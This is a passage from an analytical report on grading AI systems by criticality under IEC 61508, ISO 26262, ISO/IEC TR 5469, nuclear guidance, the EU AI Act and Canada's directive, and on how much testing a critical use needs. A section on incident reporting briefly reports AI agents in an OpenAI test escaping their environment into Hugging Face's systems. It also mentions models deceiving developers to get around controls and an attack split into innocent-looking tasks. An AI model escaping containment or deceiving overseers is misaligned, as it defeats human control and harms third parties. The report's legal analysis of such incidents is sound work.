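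Cumulation, where many small harms add up to a large one, is easy to forget with AI. A single unnecessary letter from a benefit office is a nuisance, but the fraud screen described earlier flags 4,950 honest claimants in one run. The catalogue's reliability table describes the damage from "an incorrect prediction", and an assessor who therefore considers only one error could grade such a system too low.

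Distribution can also make a system seem to need less protection than it does. Running a hospital's alert software on two servers protects against a server failure but not against misjudging a patient, because two copies of the same model make the same mistake. This is a common-cause failure, so the second copy is no reason to lower the grade for wrong outputs.

Parts of the catalogue's structure have since appeared in a German technical specification, DIN/TS 92004, published in English as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Its chapter on reliability has the same four headings as the catalogue: standard cases, robustness, intercepting errors at model level, and uncertainty estimation. A second chapter covers unwanted bias and a third covers autonomy and control, and each of the three has its own table of risk categories. The specification has no chapters on the catalogue's other three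 aspects, so a company that follows it still needs another method for areas such as data protection and functional safety.

### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns the grade to a *safety function*, a task such as "stop the robot arm when a person enters its area". Each grade, called a *safety integrity level* (SIL), corresponds to a band of permitted failure rates. The standard has one set of bands for functions that must act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously.

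| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failure each time | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that someone steps into the robot's area once every two years, and that the arm would seriously injure anyone it failed to stop for. If the factory tolerates one such injury in 1,000 years, the permitted chance of failure p follows from

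0.5 · p = 0.001, so p = 0.002.

The function may fail at most once in 500 entries (p = 0.002), which makes it SIL 2. If the arm is heavy enough to kill, the factory might tolerate only one death in 10,000 years. Then p falls to 0.0002 and the function becomes SIL 3. The required level therefore depends on how often people will tolerate the harm, which reflects its severity, and on how often somebody steps in, which reflects its likelihood.

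Such rates suit hardware that fails at random. For systematic failures in software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. A learned model fits neither approach well, and it is hard to show that it misses no more than one person in 500.

### Two ways for an emergency brake to go wrong

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, bases its grade on three judgements. *Severity* is how badly the malfunction could injure someone. *Exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* is how likely the driver or others involved are to avoid the harm.

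| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99 percent of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1 percent of driving time | At least 90 percent can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1 to 10 percent | Fewer than 90 percent can |
| 4 | – | Over 10 percent | – |

Each scale also has a class 0, for which the standard requires no safety level. The other combinations can lead to an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Adding the class numbers reproduces the standard's table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

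An automatic emergency brake can fail to brake for a pedestrian or brake hard when there is no obstacle. The grades below are illustrative, since a manufacturer would examine many more situations.

| Malfunction and use | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to brake for a pedestrian; a driver is at the wheel | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
| Brakes hard for nothing on a motorway, with a car close behind | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |
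| Fails to brake for a pedestrian; driverless shuttle in a town centre | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

In the first case the pedestrian may die, but such encounters take up little driving time, and most drivers will brake for someone they can see. In the second, neither the driver nor the person behind has much time to react. A taxi that spends half its day in dense motorway traffic would move from exposure class 3 to 4, which would raise the level to D.

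The third case involves the same malfunction as the first, and the shuttle's model could be identical to the car's. But the shuttle has no driver who could brake instead, and it meets pedestrians all day, so the level rises from A to D. A supplier therefore cannot sensibly claim that a pedestrian detector "is ASIL B" without naming the malfunction and the use, and a supplier whose model serves many uses cannot give it a single grade.

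The grades also affect the design. Every detector reports a pedestrian only when its confidence score passes a threshold, and lowering that threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more unnecessary braking. In the car with a driver, the higher grade for false braking is a reason to keep the threshold fairly high. The manufacturer could also permit full braking only below 60 kilometres an hour. This would make a false alarm on the motorway much less dangerous without improving the model, but the car would lose the benefit of full braking at high speed.

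An AI model's safety requirements come from the vehicle function it serves, so neither grade describes the AI on its own. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends the car standards to AI. Manufacturers use it with ISO 26262 and, for functions with complex sensors, also with ISO 21448. They allocate AI-related safety requirements to the AI system within the vehicle.

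### How close the AI is to the safety function

A function's grade does not show whether engineers know how to build it with AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives an example of a scheme that addresses this question. One axis is the *usage level*, which describes how the AI is involved in safety. The table below applies these levels to the robot arm.

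| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | A model sees a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no such decisions | A model reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model sets the distance at which the arm stops |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model helps to design the lens check |
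| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect | A model plans the arm's movements |
| D | Outside, and isolated so that it has no effect | A model counts finished parts |

The other axis is the *technology class*. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. A simple formula with a few hand-set parameters is usually Class I. Existing standards are not sufficient for Class II technology, but additional design and testing methods can make up for this. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code libraries under a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

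The technology class and usage level together determine whether existing safety methods are enough. They are enough for Class I at every usage level, and for any class at level D. Class II technology at levels A to C needs extra requirements that depend on the application. For Class III at those levels, no adequate approach existed when the report came out, so a developer with a Class III model has a strong incentive to isolate it and use a conventional system as the safeguard.

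Level C deserves more attention than its position suggests. Suppose a new movement planner swings the arm close to a walkway, so that people enter the arm's area five times a year instead of once every two years. If the protective stop still fails once in 500 entries, expected injuries rise from one in 1,000 years to one in 100.

The scheme does not grade severity. A model that stops a heavy robot and one that stops a small conveyor can both be classed as A1, so a team still needs a safety integrity level or something similar to grade severity.

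Standard-setters are turning the report into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. According to DIN's project notice, the first part contains requirements that companies are meant to use together with the functional safety standards that already apply to them. The second, in the British Standards Institution's *New Work Item Proposal*, gives guidance. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, consists of worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described TS 22440 as under development. Until it is finished, companies have a framework for discussing AI in safety functions but no requirements in this series to certify a product against.

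### Consequence and autonomy in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have combined two questions that the schemes above keep apart. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, by the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), sets out what developers and operators should think about before using AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, it considers how to manage an AI system based on the consequences if the AI fails and how much autonomy it has. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) says this was the first time international regulators had worked together on AI principles for the sector.

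Hypothetical uses show why both autonomy and the severity of possible harm matter. A program that summarises maintenance reports for an engineer has little autonomy, and a poor summary usually does little harm. Software that adjusts the lighting in an office block can act alone all day, but its mistakes also do little harm. An assistant that advises on cooling a reactor has little autonomy, but bad advice could have serious consequences, so the plant has to examine how operators use its advice. Software that controls the cooling by itself would need the strongest protection, because its mistakes could take effect without anyone's approval.

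CNSC, ONR and NRC stress that the paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and that any future rules would go through each regulator's normal procedure. A plant operator therefore can't cite a position on the two scales as proof of compliance.

### Should likelihood lower the grade?

The Fraunhofer catalogue grades uses by the worst possible damage alone and leaves frequency to the later risk analysis, while IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 include likelihood from the start. Grading by severity alone means nobody can lower the requirement with an optimistic guess about likelihood. This matters for AI because a model's error rate can change from one site to the next, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. But it puts very different uses in the same grade. A tool that recommends treatments to thousands of patients a day has a high protection requirement, and so does a machine that could crush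 someone's hand only if a technician opened a locked cover while it was running. With only two grades, a company may spend as much on protection for the machine as for the treatment tool.

Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different likelihoods. In ISO 26262, exposure is the likelihood of the situation, such as driving with another car close behind, and does not include the likelihood that the brake malfunctions. A company can estimate exposure from traffic data before it has built anything, and an outsider can check the figure. But if developers could use the model's failure rate to lower the grade, a low estimate would reduce the evidence they had to provide, including the evidence for that estimate. Counting exposure and leaving out the failure rate is therefore reasonable, provided that the exposure figures come from the actual place of use.

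### Should a person who could step in lower the grade?

ISO 26262 assigns a lower grade when people can prevent the harm. In the emergency brake example, changing the controllability class from 3 to 1 lowers the grade by two levels. The catalogue makes no such reduction, so recommendations for medical treatment have a high protection requirement even though a doctor may read them first. Human review can still count later as a measure that reduces the residual risk.

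Carmakers have good reason to consider how the driver can help prevent harm when they set the level of protection. Otherwise, a faulty parking sensor might need the same protection as faulty steering, even though any driver can look over her shoulder while parking. Drivers also have training, pedals within reach and a direct view of the road. ISO 26262 expects the company to justify the class it chooses, including any reliance on the driver's help.

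The argument against counting human supervision as protection is that people often cannot act in time, or do the wrong thing. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 21 metres in a second and a half, a typical time for a surprised driver to start braking. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, the driver hits her before braking, so class 2 in the table above is far too generous for that situation. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice, but the driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going slowly, and takes over. The text also repeats an order of priority from IEC 61508, in which designers first make the product inherently safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users.

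The two positions suit different failures. A driver notices when a car brakes for no reason, but a nurse cannot see that an alert is missing or that a lactate value has the wrong unit. A team should lower the grade only if the person would notice the failure without help from the failed system and has the time, means and authority to act. Few office workers who check AI outputs meet all these conditions. The catalogue's approach is safer for them because it requires the organisation to show that the review works before using it to justify a lower grade.

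### When advice becomes the decision

A grade can also become wrong after the assessment, without any change to the software. Suppose a tool gives doctors 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 of which are harmful. If the doctors catch nine in ten of the harmful ones, two get through each day. After a year of good experience and a cut in staff, they catch only three in ten, so 14 get through, seven times as many as before, even though every measurement of the model has stayed the same.

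The study of hydrogen leaks illustrates how this could happen in a plant. Its AI predicts how escaped gas will spread in a confined space and shows the result to the operators. The designers put it at usage level D because a separate conventional system performs the emergency shutdown whatever the AI predicts. This grade is convincing for the shutdown. But if operators came to use the display to decide whether a colleague may enter a room, it would influence a safety decision that nobody had graded. A wrong prediction could lead them to let her into an explosive atmosphere, and the shutdown might not protect her.

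How the grade should change depends on the scheme. Under ISO 26262, a team would have to raise the controllability class, and possibly the safety level as a result. On the nuclear regulators' two scales, the AI would have gained autonomy in practice, regardless of the level described in its manual. The catalogue's grade would stay the same because it never relied on human review, which is a strong argument for leaving such review out of the grading. The residual risk would change, however, because one of the measures had stopped working.

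The deployer is responsible for watching for this shift. If doctors used to reject 8 percent of recommendations and now reject 1 percent, either the tool has improved or they have stopped checking, and reviewing a fresh sample of cases would show which. The deployer can also record how long people spend on each case, or insert a few known errors to see who catches them, as long as someone removes the errors before they reach a patient. If the checks have become a formality, the deployer should either restore them, with enough time and staff, or regrade the tool as one that decides.

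## What does the law require as criticality rises?

The engineering schemes grade a malfunction in a particular use, whereas the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, works mainly with a list of uses. A system that falls under the list counts as *high-risk*, and its provider and deployer take on many duties, including nearly all those on robustness. The Act also contains a few bans, some transparency rules and separate duties for general-purpose models. Apart from these provisions, the Act does not require a company whose system is not high-risk to look for failure modes.

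### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess it, or to assess a product in which it is a safety component. The hospital alert described earlier would probably qualify, because software that monitors vital signs to guide treatment is normally a medical device that needs such an assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", narrowed the definition of a *safety component* in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control does not qualify. In the robot example, the model that stops the arm when a person approaches is a safety component, but the model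 that counts finished parts is not. The model that plans the arm's movements serves efficiency, but it still qualifies if a malfunction could swing the arm into someone on the walkway. The manufacturer has to trace failure modes to their consequences to determine this, so the legal class depends partly on the engineering analysis.

A system can also be high-risk because of the area it is used in. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists eight such areas: education, work, policing, migration, the courts, essential services, critical infrastructure, and biometrics such as face recognition. Annex III to the Act names specific uses within each area. One is deciding who receives, keeps or loses public benefits, so the benefit office's fraud screen is very likely high-risk. The bank's signature checker probably is not, although someone could lose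 a house if it missed a forgery.

Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm and plays only a minor role. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for deviations from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare material for such an assessment. Software that sorts incoming benefit claims by type could qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates their characteristics or behaviour, so the fraud screen could not qualify.

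Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must register the system in an EU database and document their reasons, which authorities can ask to see. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. However, providers make this judgement before sale, and a tool that only prepares material can become decisive later if the clerks stop checking its output.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

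Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for the intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse, and revise the estimates with data from actual use. It must remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, control the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and training they need. The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Finally, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, which makes it harder to adjust the thresholds to fit the results.

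Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Because the Article says "may", a provider can choose another solution if it makes the system robust enough.

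According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*, part of the Act's introduction, such a plan could include a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves "certain predetermined boundaries". This is close to interception at the application boundary. But recitals only help to interpret the law, and neither this one nor Article 15 contains a figure for the "appropriate" level that providers must reach. A provider of pedestrian detection and a provider of exam-grading software both still need something like a safety integrity level or the Fraunhofer grades to work out what level is appropriate.

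A small firm can use a simplified form for its technical documentation and a simpler quality management system, but the European Parliament and Council require it to provide the same level of protection as a larger firm.

Some deployers also need a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to systems in the listed areas, except critical infrastructure. The benefit office would therefore have to assess its fraud screen before first using it, but a hospital would not have to assess an alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. This saves work but could lead an office to overlook harms that have little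 to do with data, such as a wrongly stopped payment.

After the sale, the provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide. According to Mondaq's summary, the guide recommends continuous indicators with automatic alerts, regular tests of speed and accuracy, training for the people who supervise the system, and a contingency plan. Continuous indicators could reveal a slow decline in performance that users seldom notice, if someone checks enough outputs to know how many are right.

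Deployers have to watch for problems too. The Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna explains that a company must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on sale, if it has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions. The company also needs to know which version was running, what data went in, what came out and how the person reacted, so switching the tool off and restarting it is not enough.

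### When the duties begin

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for regulated products, but the Omnibus postponed both dates.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for systems in the listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for safety components and regulated products |
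| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Older systems intended for other users can stay exempt much longer. A company that first sells a recruitment filter in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from certifying old products again. Unfortunately, it also means that a provider may have to meet all the requirements at once if it redesigns a weak model, but not if it leaves the model alone.

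Late standards were one reason for the delay. Once the reference of a European *harmonised standard* appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on risk management and another on accuracy and robustness. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still described the preparation of standards, national authorities and the assessment system as delayed. International standards on AI management already exist, but following them does not create this presumption.

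Providers can comply without harmonised standards, but they must then show for themselves that their systems are appropriately robust. For most listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. A lack of harmonised standards can be more expensive for regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but it may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or official common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

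### Which incidents a provider must report

A high-risk system can still fail after its provider has met all these duties. Article 73 then requires the provider to report any *serious incident*, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act as defining by its consequences. These are:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
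- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The malfunction may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". Gazeta Prawna gives the example of a person who causes serious harm by acting on a wrong output. A provider therefore cannot avoid reporting an incident simply by pointing out that a doctor or clerk made the final decision. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised the definition for its many vague terms. For example, the item on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", so it is unclear whether a single unlawful refusal must be reported.

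The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline depends on the harm, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law that protects individuals | 2 days after becoming aware |
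| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

If the provider does not yet know enough, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The provider may want to fix a dangerous model immediately, but it should keep a copy of the version that failed and tell the authority before changing anything. Stopping the system is usually a safer first step than retraining it.

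The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and it must tell the European Commission. The deployer normally informs the provider. If it cannot reach the provider, it must notify the authorities itself under AESIA's guide, according to Mondaq. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

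The reporting deadlines do little against a silent failure, because they start only when the provider learns of it. Suppose a change in payroll data on 1 March makes the fraud screen flag honest women far more often than honest men, which could breach EU rules on equal treatment. If the provider learns of this on 12 June, it has 15 days to report it, until 27 June. By 12 June the fault has already been present for 103 days, and only good monitoring can shorten that delay.

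Article 73's reporting duties are narrower for medical devices, because medical device law already covers injuries and deaths. If the hospital alert misses a patient who then dies, medical device law governs the report. Article 73 would apply if the alert infringed fundamental rights, for instance by systematically overlooking patients of one ethnic group.

### Does anyone have to report today?

Published sources disagree on when the reporting duty in Article 73 begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028. They differ because the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the definition of a high-risk system and the main duties, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only providers of high-risk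 systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet, so in practice the duty binds no one until 2 December 2027.

Even then, it will not cover every system in use. The exemption for older systems applies to the whole regulation, not only the design requirements. On a plain reading, the provider of a recruitment filter released in 2027 and unchanged since will not have to report serious incidents under Article 73. Incident figures from the first years will therefore leave out many of the oldest systems, which are the most likely to have drifted.

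The Commission's guidance on the duty is not final, although Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template later that year and invited comments until 7 November. After the Omnibus changed the dates, Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft, along with the guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Providers can use the drafts to prepare, but should expect the details to change.

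### Several systems and no single event

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make the more basic objection that the draft guidance assumes one system causes one incident on one occasion. They point to petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the companies. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Harm can also build up from many small steps. In a cyberattack that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers divided the work they gave the model into tasks that each looked innocent.

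The objection is sound when applied to the guidance. The Act itself is broader, since it covers indirect causes, and Article 15 mentions errors that arise from interaction with other systems. But Article 73 leaves each provider to look for a causal link with its own system. If two models interact to produce a harmful result, each provider could examine its own product, find that it worked as designed and report nothing. Guidance to consider such interactions would help.

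It would not help with the examples of petrol and share prices, however, because neither use is on the high-risk list. Guidance cannot require a provider to report an incident with a system that Article 73 doesn't cover. That would take a longer list or a reporting duty that doesn't depend on the list.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticised the lack of channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers. The EU has since filled part of this gap. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints tool for individuals and organisations and an anonymous tool for people with inside knowledge. Both cover only companies and systems under the authority of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The complaints tool also requires people to identify themselves. It is for suspected violations of the law, so someone who notices a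 harmful pattern between two lawful systems may have no grounds for a complaint.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI told the Commission before the incident became public, and that officials called this voluntary. Legal commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

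Article 73 can hardly have required a report, because the incident happened before the article applied and during an internal test rather than in a high-risk system on the market. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, is a more plausible basis. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it as requiring providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It is unclear whether a break-in at another company amounts to any of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property. It is also unclear how far the duty covers unreleased models, which matters because one of the two models involved was not yet public.

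American state laws leave similar doubts. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, and that the deception occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that reporting was arguably not mandatory. They argue that the duty to report should not depend on such conditions, because an authority often needs a report to find out whether they hold. They would rather base the duty on how much an event could teach the government or the public about a risk.

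The same problem affects Article 73. Suppose a hospital's dictation tool turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty" and a pharmacist catches the error by chance. No listed harm has occurred, so the provider doesn't have to report it, although other hospitals using the tool would learn as much from this error as from one that killed a patient. Authorities could require a short notice when only luck prevented serious harm, since reports of every near miss would swamp them.

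### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government rates systems on a four-level scale, whereas the EU uses a list. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019 and amended several times since, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people and businesses. Before using a system, the department answers a questionnaire that determines the system's level. The level depends on the likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment, and on how long those effects would last.

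| Level | Effect of the decision | How lasting it is |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely to be reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

The duties grow with the level. In the Treasury Board's original table, systems at levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Contingency plans or backup systems were compulsory from level III. A senior official had to approve level III systems, and the Treasury Board had to approve level IV systems.

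This is closer to the engineering schemes than the AI Act is, and it shares one of their difficulties. The questionnaire gives points for risk and for safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points may reduce its risk score by 15 percent. A benefits system with a score of 54 percent, which is in level III (51 to 75 percent), would drop to 54 × 0.85 ≈ 46 percent, which is in level II. Under the original table, the department would then no longer need a contingency plan, even though a total outage would harm claimants just as much as before.

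The Canadian directive has a clear advantage over the AI Act because its definition includes systems with fixed rules. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that just executes rules written by people. Robodebt, which divided annual pay by 26, would probably have fallen outside the Act, whereas a Canadian department would have had to assess it under the directive.

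### Learned safety functions in machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and for machines with such systems built in. A manufacturer whose robot relies on a learned model to stop the arm may therefore need an outside assessor, whereas it could have approved a conventional light barrier itself. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learns only in the factory and stays fixed afterwards, although its errors can be just as hard to predict.

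The regulation also requires such machines to stay within their defined task and area of movement. People must be able to correct them at all times, and the manufacturer must arrange for the machine to record data on safety-related decisions. After an accident, investigators could use these records to see whether the model missed the person or recognised her too late.

The Omnibus removed most of the overlap with the AI Act. Article 6 still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but the detailed requirements will come from machinery law. The European Parliament and Council have instructed the Commission to add rules there on matters such as risk management, robustness, monitoring and incident reporting. The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and offer a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Cars and aircraft have a similar arrangement, so a maker of emergency brakes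 will find its AI requirements mainly in vehicle law, alongside existing rules on braking.

### Is a list of uses too coarse?

Critics of the list say that it includes harmless tools and misses dangerous ones, and the EU's own amendments support both complaints. The European Parliament and Council accept that the old definition of a safety component risked classifying systems as high-risk when the danger did not justify it. They also say that providers of systems that are not high-risk may need sensitive data to correct bias, and give the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can restrict people's rights or keep some groups from public services if they are biased. The new provision allows such a correction but does not require it.

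The list also makes few distinctions among the systems it includes. A tool that ranks applicants for a summer job and one that helps decide asylum claims are both high-risk and carry much the same formal duties, although a wrong asylum decision can lead to someone's death. Any stricter requirement for the asylum tool has to come from how the word "appropriate" is interpreted, and the provider interprets it first.

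The main argument for the list is that people can predict the result. A company that plans a recruitment filter can read Annex III and know, before it writes any code, that the filter will be high-risk. Estimating a low error rate won't change that classification. In Canada, by contrast, a department answers the questions about its own system, and a few optimistic answers can lower the system's level. The list also makes enforcement easier, because an authority only has to show what the system is for. An essay in Tech Policy Press on ChatGPT and the Act adds that the law created an administrative body that can update and enforce its rules. The Commission can extend Annex III without a new law, so it could later add a tool for public permits.

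That reply is good but incomplete. Authorities usually learn that a use is missing from the list because it has harmed people, and Article 73 does not require anyone to report harm from unlisted uses. The Omnibus also showed that the EU can postpone duties as well as add them. The rules are also less predictable in borderline cases, where a provider must decide whether a system's role is minor or whether a malfunction would endanger someone.

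A list is still a reasonable way to decide who must carry out a thorough analysis, because that decision should not depend on the analysis itself, but it is a poor way to decide how much protection a system needs. The EU should add grades within the high-risk class and require a tested fallback for systems in the top grade. Until it does, the benefit office and the robot maker have to grade the consequences of errors themselves. Companies outside the list should do the same if an error could cause someone to lose their home or their life.

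## How much evidence of robustness does a critical use need?

The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the engineering schemes call for more protection as criticality rises, but a provider still has to decide how many tests are enough. The provider can start from a tolerable rate of harm, convert it into a failure rate for the model, and work out how much testing would demonstrate that rate. Such testing is feasible for moderately low failure rates, but not for the lower rates that people expect of aircraft.

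### From a rate of harm to a requirement on the model

Take an automated truck that carries pallets through a warehouse. A learned model looks for people in the camera picture, and a separate monitor can stop the truck if the model overlooks someone. Four figures determine how often the truck injures a person:

- People step into its path 0.1 times per hour, or once in ten hours.
- The model misses 0.001 of them, or one in 1,000.
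- The monitor misses 0.05 of the people whom the model has missed.
- When the truck fails to stop, it injures the person in 0.1 of cases, because most people jump aside.

The rate of injury is the product of the four:

0.1 per hour × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 per hour,

or 5 in 10 million per hour. A company with 1,000 trucks, each running 2,000 hours a year, should expect one injury a year.

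The company can also calculate backwards. If it tolerates that rate and knows the other three figures, the model may miss at most

0.0000005 / (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.001,

or one person in 1,000. Testers can check this requirement, whereas they can't check "the truck must be safe".

The monitor's figure is the easiest to get wrong. In a test with ordinary encounters, the monitor may well miss only one person in twenty. But the monitor matters only when the model has missed someone, and those people are not typical. They may be crouching behind a pallet or wearing dark clothes in a dark aisle. A monitor that uses the same camera might miss half of them, because it fails on the same inputs as the model. The injury rate would then be ten times as high, at 5 in a million per hour, and the company should expect ten injuries a year. To get back to one, the company would need a model that misses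 only one person in 10,000.

Engineers faced the same problem with conventional software when they had separate teams write several versions of a program, assuming that the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates where it matters most. A company should therefore measure how often the monitor catches the model's misses, rather than multiply the two failure rates from separate tests.

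### The rule of three

Suppose testers stage 3,000 encounters and the model detects the person every time. Its miss rate is probably not zero, so they need to know how high it could still be. If the true rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

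(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher failure rate. This reasoning gives the *rule of three*, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. For 3,000 encounters, the bound is one in 1,000, the level required for the truck. If the model misses one person during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need roughly 4,700 encounters to support the same claim.

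| Failure rate to rule out | Trials or hours without failure | In practice |
|---|---|---|
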